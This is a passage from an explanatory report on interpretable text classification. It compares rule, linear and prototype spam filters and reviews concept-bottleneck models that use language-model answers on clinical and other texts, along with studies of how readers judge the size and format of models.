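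Each kind of filter came in three versions. The first used single words, and the second could also use pairs of words, such as "computer science". The third could use word pairs too, but Pazzani inverted the labels of a random 20% of the training messages so that these filters made mistakes on a fifth of the original mail.

| | Single words | Word pairs | Word pairs, 20% of labels inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
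| Rules | 0.015 | −0.135 | −0.105 |
| Linear model | 0.421 | 0.518 | −0.120 |
| Prototypes | 0.677 | 1.06 | 0.195 |

Pazzani made eight comparisons and corrected the significance tests for that number. With word pairs, prototypes scored significantly higher than both rules and linear models, and the evidence was stronger for the advantage over rules. Pazzani used one-sided tests, which only detect differences in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, the advantage over linear models would only just remain significant.

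Word pairs made less difference. They raised the average for prototypes by 0.38, a marginally significant effect after the correction, and had no significant effect on the other two forms. Pazzani had expected readers to value pairs because "goat cheese" made more sense than "goat" in his earlier work on restaurants. Some pairs in the e-mail prototypes, such as "talk begins", are equally clear, but others, such as "you can" and "the end", are little more informative than single words. Pairs also seem to improve accuracy only slightly. In *A Study Using n-gram Features for Text Categorization*, Fürnkranz (1998) used RIPPER to sort 20,000 newsgroup articles by topic. In his best setting, the error fell from 46.2% with single words to 45.3% with pairs and 45.1% with sequences of up to three words. Longer sequences did not reduce it further.

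Inverting the labels tested whether readers could recognise a bad filter. Students rated the inaccurate prototypes and the inaccurate linear model significantly lower than the accurate ones, but they rated accurate and inaccurate rules about the same. The scale went down to −3, so they had room to rate the bad rules lower. Pazzani suggests that the wrong labels changed which words appeared in the linear model, and doubts that people would notice small changes in the weights. A few odd words may have been enough to put the students off. There was only one inaccurate filter of each kind, and a different random choice of labels might have produced a more convincing one.

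The whole study has the same limitation, because all nine filters came from one person's mail, with one example for each cell of the table. We can therefore infer from the significance tests what similar students would think of these nine filters, but not whether prototypes learned from another mailbox would also come first. The baseball study, by contrast, used three equations from each method.

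The three forms differed in presentation as well as logic. Among the single-word filters, the linear model listed 30 words with their weights, while the prototypes had 15 words and no numbers. Pazzani points out that a linear model could instead show its words in green and red, with brighter colours for larger weights. Students might have liked that version as much as the prototypes, since the underlying calculation is very similar.

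The ratings don't show whether the students could predict a filter's decisions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested prediction directly, using a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Students guessed its outputs before and after seeing explanations, which were word weights, rules or similar reviews. They were right about 63% of the time beforehand. Word weights raised this by 1.0 percentage points, rules by 1.7 and similar reviews by 3.7, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Students' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate the network's response to an edited case.

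### Rules and their exceptions

Pazzani had planned to study only rules. After seeing what RIPPER and other rule learners produced under many settings, he concluded that their rules were easy to follow but not credible. He thinks this is because readers can easily imagine counterexamples. A rule that discards every message containing "XXX" as pornography will also discard mail about Super Bowl XXX. The homework message is another counterexample. A rule treats a few words as sufficient for a decision, so a single exception shows it is wrong. A prototype can include "business" without implying that every message about business is unwanted.

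The explanation is plausible, but the study asked students only for ratings, not reasons. They may instead have disliked the words in RIPPER's rules. One rule discards any message that contains "over", "you" and "can", which would look arbitrary in any format.

Better evidence comes from people who wrote their own filters. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience built filters to remove unwanted comments on political videos. Without being asked to look for counterexamples, some hesitated to add a keyword to a rule because it could also appear in harmless comments.

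*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier whose rules can include exceptions. The rules are written in ordinary language, and a language model applies them to each document. When a rule gives the wrong answer for a training example, another language model proposes an exception and the program rewrites the rule. One rule predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if doctors discharge the patient while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. Its exceptions cover stable patients who have not started cancer treatment and have no new complications. A reader who thinks of such a patient can see that the rule already allows for the case, but each exception makes the rule longer.

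### Correcting a filter

Rules may still be the better choice for someone who wants to change a filter, because deleting a rule affects only the messages that matched it. Adding a word to a prototype can affect any message containing that word, depending on the message's other words. If we added "class" to the discard list, the student's message would still go through, with three words against two, but a message containing "class" that had been tied would now be discarded. Pazzani acknowledged that users would find such effects hard to foresee, and planned an editor that would show the effects on the training messages. So his results don't contradict Cohen's claim that rules are easy to edit.

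Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, studied how people try to correct a filter. They used 122 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron, which two learning programs had sorted into four folders. Thirteen students without a computer science background went through printed messages with pens, commenting on the folder and on one of three explanations:

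- **Rules:** the RIPPER rule that had decided the case, followed by the other rules.
- **Keywords:** up to five words in the message that supported the chosen folder, and up to five that counted against it.
- **Similarity:** an earlier message that had strongly influenced the decision, with the important shared words highlighted.

Of the 13 people, nine ranked rules as the easiest to understand and seven liked them best. If everyone had chosen a favourite at random, seven or more would have picked rules about 10% of the time, so the evidence about preference is weak. The result for understanding would be much less likely by chance.

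This seems to conflict with Pazzani's finding, but Stumpf and colleagues' participants judged explanations of individual messages, while Pazzani's students judged whole filters they might use. The Enron rules could also refer to the sender. One put every message from a particular colleague in the folder for job applications, and a participant called it "a really good filter". It is harder to think of a counterexample to that rule than to a rule about "business" and "you".

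The keyword lists were the closest thing in the study to a pair of prototypes, and participants had trouble with the words that counted against a folder. They read that the program would have been more certain without those words in the message, and none of them had anything good to say about this explanation. Pazzani's prototypes present the same kind of evidence as a list of words for the other class, but with four folders there is no single other class.

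The participants made 331 suggestions for improving the filters. Of these, 53% were to add or remove words, and 12% were to change a word's importance. Others wanted the program to treat different forms of a word as the same, or to file a reply with the message it answered. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing learning methods could use about half of the suggestions. Participants disagreed with the program on 28% of messages, and their corrections were wrong on 6% of all messages, judging by where the employee had filed them.

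### Filters written in ordinary language

A user can now describe unwanted messages to a language model instead of choosing keywords. Wang and colleagues compared writing instructions for a 2023 version of GPT-4 with two older methods, writing keyword rules and labelling examples for a conventional learning program. Each participant spent 15 minutes on each method. The researchers tested each participant's filters on 100 comments that person had already labelled.

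The three kinds of filter had similar overall accuracy, but written instructions caught a larger share of the unwanted comments, 23 percentage points more than rules and 21 points more than labelled examples. Participants still had no significant overall preference. People who chose rules valued knowing exactly what the filter would remove. Those who wrote instructions could not always tell why the model had made a decision, and one was puzzled when it removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Some responded by listing the insults to remove in their instructions, much like keyword rules.

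Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, tried to make such instructions easier to revise. Their filter has a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what to leave alone, and four examples. When it makes mistakes, a language model summarises what they have in common and proposes a few limited changes for the user to choose from. In an experiment, all 16 social media users preferred this to a program that rewrote the instructions automatically. They also found the changes easier to interpret, and the two kinds of filter performed about equally well. This approach may avoid the editing problem with prototypes, because users can keep a list for each side without working out every change themselves. But the lists don't determine the decision as a prototype's lists do, because the language model still has to interpret them.

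Readers may also prefer sentences when the classifier is not their own. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants saw explanations of a system that identifies fake product reviews. They described explanations in ordinary language as clear and easy to follow, while highlighted words seemed arbitrary and left them to work out the reasoning. They also found the sentences more persuasive, which helps only when the classifier is right.

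## How can a text classifier be made to use the vocabulary of experts?

The words that best separate two classes are often not the ones an expert would use to explain the difference. In the mailbox that Pazzani studied, "com" occurred much more often in unwanted mail, but nobody would give it as a reason for deleting a message. In medical notes, one idea can also appear in many words. A doctor thinks of shortness of breath as a single symptom, but a note may describe it as "breathless", "dyspnoea" or "can't finish a sentence". A classifier with one variable per word treats these as unrelated. It also counts the words in "denies chest pain" as if the patient had chest pain.

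### Phrases instead of words

An early remedy was to use phrases that reflect the grammar of a sentence. *A Case Study in Using Linguistic Phrases for Text Categorization*, by Fürnkranz, Mitchell and Riloff, tested this in the late 1990s on the web pages of computer science departments. The word "student" appears on most of these pages, but the sentence "I am a student of computer science" appears mainly on students' home pages. The program AutoSlog-TS turned such sentences into patterns like "I am …", "… is student" and "student of …", and each pattern became a yes-or-no variable.

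RIPPER then sorted 4,158 pages from four universities into seven classes. It was right 77.8% of the time with words, 74.5% with phrases and 77.1% with both. Putting every page in the catch-all class "other" would have scored 73.8%. Phrases did worse than words because each phrase is rare, so RIPPER left more pages in "other". However, the pages it picked out using phrases were usually correct. One rule recognised a student's home page by the words "my", "am" and "student" and a seven-digit number. It matched 163 pages, five of them wrongly. A similar rule with the pattern "… is student" in place of "am" matched 137 pages, all correctly.

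The phrases also made more sense than simple word pairs. The best phrases for staff pages included "manager of …", while the best pairs included "rice edu". But a phrase still depends on the writer's exact wording, so the pattern "student at …" misses a page containing "students at".

### Questions as variables

Language models make it possible to use the meaning of a passage as a variable, whatever its wording. The current approach has four steps:

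1. An expert or a language model writes a list of questions, such as "Does the note mention shortness of breath?"
2. A language model answers every question for every document in the training data.
3. A learning program fits a sparse linear model, or a set of rules, to the table of answers.
4. For a new document, the language model answers the same questions and the fitted model combines the answers into a prediction.

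Researchers call this a concept bottleneck model, because the prediction depends on the document only through the answers. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 for models that classify images.

Suppose our hospital receives this invented admission note: "84-year-old woman, fall at home last night. Muddled since this morning, per daughter. Gets puffed walking to the bathroom. Denies chest pain. Lives with daughter." The prototype classifier from the start of the report would predict a short stay, because the note contains "walking" from the short-stay list and none of the words "breathless", "confused" and "frail". A logistic regression on four questions might work like this:

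| Question | Answer | Weight | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient short of breath? | Yes ("puffed") | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Is the patient newly confused? | Yes ("muddled") | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does the patient have chest pain? | No | −0.5 | 0 |
| Does the patient live alone? | No | 0.8 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |

The sum is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% risk of a long stay. A doctor who disagrees can check each answer against the note and each weight against experience. If the language model had misinterpreted "puffed", the sum would have been −0.5 and the risk 38%.

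### A radiologist's questions

*CHiLL* (McInerney, Young and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on hospital records. It used Flan-T5, a language model that a hospital can run on its own computers, so no patient data has to leave the building. For three tasks, the questions covered the ten most common diagnosis codes, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For a fourth task, classifying chest X-ray reports, a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?"

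The classifier can use each answer as a yes or no, or as a probability. For example, if the language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2 (other words get the rest), the classifier uses 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The table compares the ranking accuracy (AUC) of both versions with that of linear models on word counts and that of ClinicalBERT, an opaque neural network trained on medical text.

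| Model | Diagnosis groups | Readmission in 30 days | Death in hospital | X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, yes or no | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Questions, probabilities | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

The questions were clearly less accurate than ClinicalBERT on most tasks. With yes-or-no answers, which are the easiest to read, they also did worse than 100 words on all four tasks. The X-ray comparison is somewhat unfair to the questions, because a program assigned the findings by searching the report's text, which helps any model that sees the words themselves. Twelve questions are also far fewer variables than 100 words, and with only 30 words the linear model did worse than the yes-or-no questions on every task.

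Before seeing the X-ray model's weights, the radiologist marked which questions should support each of the 12 findings. For only five findings was the question with the largest weight one the radiologist had marked. Ranking all the questions by weight agreed with the marks better than chance for ten of the 12 findings, though the average AUC was a modest 0.67.

Some weights had the wrong sign. A dark area at the top of the lung suggests air around the lung, which can make part of it collapse, but the model counted it as evidence against a collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find something so urgent often don't go on to report the collapse. The model also counted consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) against pneumonia. An expert vocabulary therefore doesn't prevent the wrong signs found in ordinary regression, but because each question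 is a variable, an analyst can constrain the sign of its weight as they would for age or blood pressure.

In one case, the vocabulary helped reveal an error in the data. The model predicted fluid in the lungs for a report labelled as showing none. The radiologist looked at the answers behind the prediction, reread the report and decided the label was wrong.

### Questions from a language model

Writing 105 questions takes an expert's time, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that useful concepts for text are hard to list in advance. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had GPT-4 propose them. Their text bottleneck model starts with no concepts and repeats this procedure 30 times:

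1. Find training texts that the model gets wrong and that its current concepts can't tell apart.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4 and ask for a new concept that separates them.
3. Have GPT-4 score each text on the new concept, usually as +1, −1 or 0, and quote the passage that supports its answer.
4. Fit the linear model again, and keep the concept if the predictions improve enough.

For example, two restaurant reviews may both praise the food and atmosphere, but one gives three stars and complains about the limited menu. The program can then add "menu variety" as a concept. The final model has at most 30 concepts.

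Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. The table gives average accuracy for the nine classification data sets.

| Method | Sentiment (3 data sets) | Other tasks (6 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Text bottleneck model | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5, trained further on the task | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 with up to ten examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |
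| DeBERTa, a smaller neural network | 82.5% | 71.8% |
| Naive Bayes on words | 64.3% | 49.4% |

The readable model classified sentiment about as well as the best opaque one. Opinions about a product divide into opinions about its parts, and a weighted sum combines them well. Its accuracy on fake news was 75.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-3.5, and on patents it was 46.4%, compared with 60.4%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the concepts in such tasks depend on one another. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

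One model, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, relied on some suspicious concepts that concerned only one of the two sentences. Researchers already knew that its data set contained accidental clues of this kind, but a reader could also find them by looking at the model's list of concepts.

The method needs one query per concept for each new text, so 250 test texts and 30 concepts require 7,500 queries. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) criticises it for this and uses a text-comparison model to label the concepts instead. *ClinStructor* (2025), designed for clinical notes, extracts all its features in one step.

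### Naming patterns found in the data

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, first finds useful patterns in the texts and then asks a language model to name them. It starts with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of 1,536 numbers. Together the numbers capture much of the meaning, but no single number means anything to a reader. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder therefore converts each list into a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text, and tries to reconstruct the original numbers from them.

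According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the usual version keeps most features inactive by applying a lasso penalty to their activations. HypotheSAEs gets the same effect by setting all but the most active features to zero. It then works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with roughly a thousand features on the texts, without using the outcome.
2. Fit a lasso that predicts the outcome from these features, and adjust λ until exactly 20 have non-zero coefficients.
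3. For each of the 20, show GPT-4o ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them.
4. Repeat this to get three candidate names, and keep the one that best separates another 200 texts.

To test the descriptions, Movva and colleagues discarded the activations and had a language model decide which of the 20 descriptions applied to each new text. A regression then predicted the outcome from these answers. For pairs of headlines that a website had tested on its readers, the descriptions predicted with an AUC of 0.69 which headline got more clicks. Three other methods that produce named features scored 0.62 to 0.66. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Across the headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the 60 descriptions were statistically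 significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method.

An earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of these phrases in the speeches identified the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant descriptions from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74. The phrase list shows that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, but not what they said about them. The corresponding description is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", which a political scientist can interpret without going back to the speeches.

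The names can be checked against topic labels assigned by people. Movva and colleagues built an outcome from five such labels on Wikipedia articles and tested whether the method would rediscover them. It found two exactly. For the other three, it found related topics that were too broad or too narrow, such as highways in New York State instead of roads throughout the Northeast.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, where other researchers have reported disappointing results. A doctor who already has a list of symptoms should therefore ask about them directly, and could use an autoencoder to look for what the list leaves out. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs by letting researchers specify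 other variables to account for when selecting features. Accounting for a confounder can reverse a feature's association with the outcome, as it did for the kidney stone operations.

### When the answers are wrong

A language model's answers can be much less reliable in one domain than in another. Ludan and colleagues asked crowd workers to answer the same questions as GPT-4. The workers and GPT-4 agreed 82% of the time on average for restaurant reviews, but only 57% of the time for fake news. One reason for the low agreement on fake news was a concept called "fact checking", for which GPT-4 answered that statements could be verified although it had no access to outside sources.

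Random errors by the language model make a variable look less important. Suppose half of all patients have a symptom that raises the risk of a long stay by 30 percentage points. If the language model gets the symptom wrong for 20% of patients, whether or not they have it, the difference between the "yes" and "no" groups shrinks to (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 30 = 18 points. The classifier may then shift some of the weight to a correlated variable. In the readmission task, coronary artery disease was one of the most important variables when Flan-T5 supplied the diagnoses, but not when McInerney and colleagues used the actual diagnosis codes. They suspect that Flan-T5's wrong answers caused this.

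Long notes can make false positives more common. Flan-T5 read each note in up to four pieces, and the program kept the highest value for each question. If each piece had a 5% chance of a false "yes" and the errors were independent, a four-piece note would have a 19% chance of at least one.

Several proposals try to limit the damage. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, by Tan, combines machine-made answers with human ones during training. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how uncertain each answer is and accounts for this when fitting the model. Another approach is to choose concepts that are easy to judge. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses single adjectives to recognise both hate speech and replies to it, on the grounds that language models assess such adjectives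 well.

A better language model also helps. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of a severe form of lung failure, found that concepts a LLaMA model extracted from clinical notes gave results 7% to 24% better than concepts from ClinicalBERT. The 2023 error rates therefore probably overstate how often current models would be wrong, but a hospital would still need to measure the error rate on its own notes. McInerney and colleagues measured it on 50 reports for which the radiologist answered the questions by hand.

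### When a feature means more than its name

Leakage occurs when a feature carries information about the outcome that isn't clear from its name, or when it restates the outcome. McInerney and colleagues give the example of predicting death with the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" When they asked Flan-T5 to predict death directly, its answers had an AUC of 0.816, slightly higher than that of the model with 12 questions. Adding this question might therefore improve the predictions, but a doctor would learn nothing about the reasons for them.

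Three of Ludan's team reviewed the concepts for six data sets and judged that 15% leaked the outcome in this way and another 25% repeated earlier concepts. Movva and colleagues found the same leakage in a competing method, which predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did. One of the competing method's best features was whether the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

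Experts can also write questions that give away the label. McInerney and colleagues excluded two X-ray findings because the radiologist's questions already asked about them. But they kept cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), although one of the questions asked whether the patient had an enlarged heart.

Leakage is harder to notice when the question is sensible but the numerical answer carries extra information. The death task may be an example. The linear model had an AUC of 0.697 with the ten actual diagnosis codes, 0.699 with Flan-T5's yes-or-no answers about the same diagnoses, and 0.752 with Flan-T5's probabilities for those answers. Probabilities that reflected only whether a patient had each diagnosis would be unlikely to predict death better than the diagnoses themselves, so they may also reflect how ill the patient sounds. This evidence is only suggestive, because errors in the codes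 could explain part of the gap and the margins of error overlap.

Yes-or-no answers leave less room for such information, but they reduce accuracy. Some researchers have instead replaced each concept's single number with a long list of numbers, which leaves more room. *ShifaMind* (2026), which presents a system for assigning diagnosis codes, criticises this because it makes the concepts harder to inspect. Its own system uses the concepts to restrict what the rest of the network can pass on. For images, *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the picture with a written caption and classifies only the caption. It describes this as free of leakage by construction, since nothing else from the picture reaches the classifier, but the caption itself could still name the class.

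HypotheSAEs offers a way to measure how much a name leaves out. For any yes-or-no feature, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S of the name − S of the feature| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the name fits. It is the smaller of two rates: how often the feature is active when the description applies, and how often the description applies when the feature is active. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts without the feature and the share to which the description doesn't apply.

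Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines and raises the chance of winning more clicks by 30 percentage points. If its description also applies to 10% of headlines and m is 0.9, the bound is 0.1/0.9, or 11 points, so the description must raise that chance by at least 19 points. If m is only 0.7, the bound is 33 points, and the description might not predict clicks at all, even though the feature does.

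### Checking the step from text to answer

A reader can follow exactly how the prediction is calculated from the answers, but not how the language model arrived at the answers. The quotations in text bottleneck models let a reader check whether a passage occurs in the text and supports the answer, but they don't show that the passage led the model to that answer.

McInerney and colleagues recommend questions whose answers a doctor can verify in the record, such as whether a report describes an enlarged heart, rather than questions that call for a prediction, such as whether the patient is at risk of death. They also warn that doctors may not check even verifiable answers, and may trust a wrong answer because the explanation makes medical sense. Nobody is likely to check 105 answers for every report. A program could list the few that contributed most to the sum, but the list would omit any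 symptom the language model had overlooked, because a "no" contributes nothing. In the hospital example, a doctor who checked only the two "yes" answers would not discover a mistaken "no" about living alone.

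## How is comprehensibility measured, and is a shorter model easier to understand?

Most of the methods described so far assume that a shorter model is easier to understand. A doctor, for example, can check four answers more easily than 105. Researchers relied on this assumption long before they tested it. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Pazzani's remark in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Several studies have since examined the question, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured.

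### Counting rules, tests and coefficients

Size is the easiest measure to compute. A program can count rules, tests or coefficients without asking people, so the count can serve as the complexity term in an objective. But counts are hard to compare between models of different forms. For the six hospital patients, the decision list tests admissions and then age, while the equation has three variables and gives a result that the hospital compares with seven days.

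| What we count | Decision list | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 2 | 3 |
| Rules plus tests, or non-zero coefficients | 4 | 3 |
| Numbers to remember | 2 | 5 |
| Steps to classify patient F | 2 comparisons | 3 multiplications, 3 additions, 1 comparison |

The equation is larger on three of these counts and smaller on the other. To decide which model is simpler, we would need to know how many comparisons are as hard as one multiplication, and that probably differs between readers.

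Whether rules or a linear model is shorter depends on the pattern. Suppose a patient is at high risk with at least three of five symptoms. A linear scoring system needs only one point per symptom and a cut-off, while a rule set needs a rule for every group of three symptoms, or ten rules with 30 tests in total. Rules are shorter if two drugs cure only patients who take exactly one of them. Two rules with two tests each are enough, but a linear model can't make these predictions unless it includes the product of the two variables.

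Even with two decision lists, which one is shorter can depend on whether we count rules or tests. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim print two lists learned from records of 8,124 mushrooms. Both lists identify all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms without a mistake, but one has 11 rules with 13 tests in total, and the other has seven rules with 35 tests.

### Agreement with what experts already know

Counting violations, as in the dementia study, takes account of what the tests mean, but it requires someone to say which direction is right. It also doesn't penalize a model that gives every patient the same prediction. A doctor learns nothing from such a model, yet it scores perfectly on both size and agreement because it has no tests and therefore no violations.

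Where doctors already follow a protocol, researchers can compare a model with it case by case. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, did this with the records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes. Their protocol had two rules, based on public health guidelines. One predicts diabetes for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a blood glucose level of at least 126. The other predicts no diabetes for a BMI of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100. Neither rule applies to a woman with a BMI of 27. They define

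relative accuracy = cases that both the protocol and the model get right / cases that the protocol gets right

This measure addresses the worry that a new model may be more accurate overall but still make mistakes that the old protocol would have avoided. A hospital could be liable for those mistakes.

Sirocchi and colleagues compared two neural networks. One learned only from the data, while the other was trained with 2.5 times the usual weight on cases that the protocol gets right. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, 76.2% and 76.5%, but relative accuracy rose from 0.903 to 0.965. We would expect this rise, since the training emphasised the kind of case that relative accuracy counts.

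They also measured whether a model's reasons resemble those of the protocol:

1. Extract a set of rules from the network.
2. Divide each variable into intervals at every threshold that occurs in the protocol or in the extracted rules.
3. For each patient, find the protocol's rule and the model's rule that apply. Mark each interval with 1 if a rule allows it and 0 if it does not.
4. Calculate the share of intervals on which the two rules agree, and average over all patients.

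Suppose a woman has a BMI of 35 and a glucose level of 150, and the model's rule predicts diabetes for any glucose level of at least 140.

| Interval | Protocol | Model |
|---|---|---|
| BMI up to 25 | 0 | 1 |
| BMI 25 to 30 | 0 | 1 |
| BMI 30 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Glucose up to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose 100 to 126 | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose 126 to 140 | 1 | 0 |
| Glucose 140 or more | 1 | 1 |

Both rules predict diabetes, but they agree on only four of the seven intervals, so the similarity is 0.57. In the experiment, the network that learned from the protocol matched the protocol's reasons more closely than the other network did, whether the researchers extracted two rules or twelve.

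Neither measure tests whether a reader can understand the model. Both networks are opaque, and a network could reach a relative accuracy of 1 even if no one could follow it. A model whose reasons are better than the protocol's will also get a lower similarity score.

### Asking people to rate a model or to use it

The easiest way to involve readers is to ask them to rate a model, but studies differ in what readers rate. The neurologists and the baseball fans rated how willing they were to use a model. In other studies, readers rated how easy a model was to use, how understandable it was, or how plausible it was. The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days would rate high on ease of use but low on plausibility, so we should not expect these studies to agree on whether shorter models rate higher.

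Another way to measure comprehensibility is to give readers a task. Muggleton and colleagues tested whether people could apply a learned definition. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Muggleton's team also studied how long people spent inspecting a definition, whether they recognised what it meant, and how long they took to name it. Someone who names a definition "great-grandfather" has connected it with something they know, whereas a person can apply it correctly by following the steps mechanically. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) timed people on other tasks with decision trees, including explaining a classification and validating part of a model.

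Task performance doesn't show whether people believe a model, because a neurologist could apply the rule about not knowing the date without a mistake and still disbelieve it. Response time is also ambiguous, because people may take longer when a model is confusing or when they are reading it carefully. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for clinical decisions, people took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined textual and visual one. They spent no more time on cases with wrong explanations than on those with correct ones, so they probably spent the extra seconds reading the additional material rather than checking it.

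### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of size in rule sets. The researchers recruited 900 people online and told them that a program had studied a group of aliens and learned which meals or medicines suited each one. A typical rule recommended dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens that could help or mislead them. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could change one feature at a time.

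For each question, participants predicted what the program would recommend, checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether a given recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
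| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In this experiment, a new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. The effects of length are less certain than those of concepts. After a correction for the number of tests, they are significant only for medicines according to the printed p-values, but only for meals according to the paper's text.

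The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would affect the answer than to make a simple prediction, about the same delay that adding 14 to 18 lines would have caused. A doctor who wonders what would happen if a patient were ten years younger is asking the harder kind of question.

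None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Measured by mistakes, a set of ten lines was therefore about as comprehensible as a set of two, and the shorter set had an advantage only in response time. Lage and colleagues think accuracy did not change significantly because they told participants to put it before speed. They also excluded everyone who did badly on the practice questions, leaving 367 people, so the results describe readers who could already use such rules.

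Participants also rated how hard each set of rules was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings mostly followed the response times. Eight more lines raised the rated difficulty by about 0.4, and four more concepts raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. But participants earned more per hour if they finished quickly, so they had a reason to dislike anything that slowed them down.

The effect of defining concepts separately is surprising, because breaking a complicated condition into named parts should make it easier to understand, as Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim expect. In their example, a model checks whether an odd number of five conditions are true. It needs 16 rules with five tests each when written as a flat list, but only eight rules with two tests each when it uses three intermediate concepts. They cite an experiment by Ute Schmid and colleagues (2017) on definitions of family relationships,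 which partly confirmed that people understand a program better if its structure makes it shorter. Giving the intermediate concepts meaningful names did not consistently make people faster.

These findings may be compatible. In the alien experiment, each defined concept appeared only twice, so defining it saved little reading, while in the example with five conditions the definitions remove 64 of the 80 tests. The alien concepts also had no meaning outside the experiment, whereas a doctor already knows what heart failure is and does not have to look up the definition each time a rule mentions it.

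### Tables, trees and rules

The same predictions can be easier to work out in one format than in another. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, measured the accuracy, speed and confidence of inexperienced readers answering questions using models of credit risk. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, readers preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the other formats.

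Other studies have favored different formats, so the best one seems to depend on the task. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), an experiment on investment strategies found that people made decisions better with trees than with tables. In another, structured text worked better than both when people had to find particular conditions. A table puts every variable in a fixed place, which helps a reader who knows all the facts about a case, while text may be easier to search for one condition.

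Studies agree more that unordered rules are easier to use than ordered ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who proposed the seven-term objective for decision sets, found that people were faster and more accurate with their models than with Bayesian rule lists. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used rule models of credit card data to make two predictions. The students were most accurate with two kinds of rule set and least accurate with a Bayesian rule list. They took less than half as long with models from the paper's own method as with those from RIPPER. The paper's method favours small models and lets one test accept several values, so the survey doesn't separate the effect of format from that of size.

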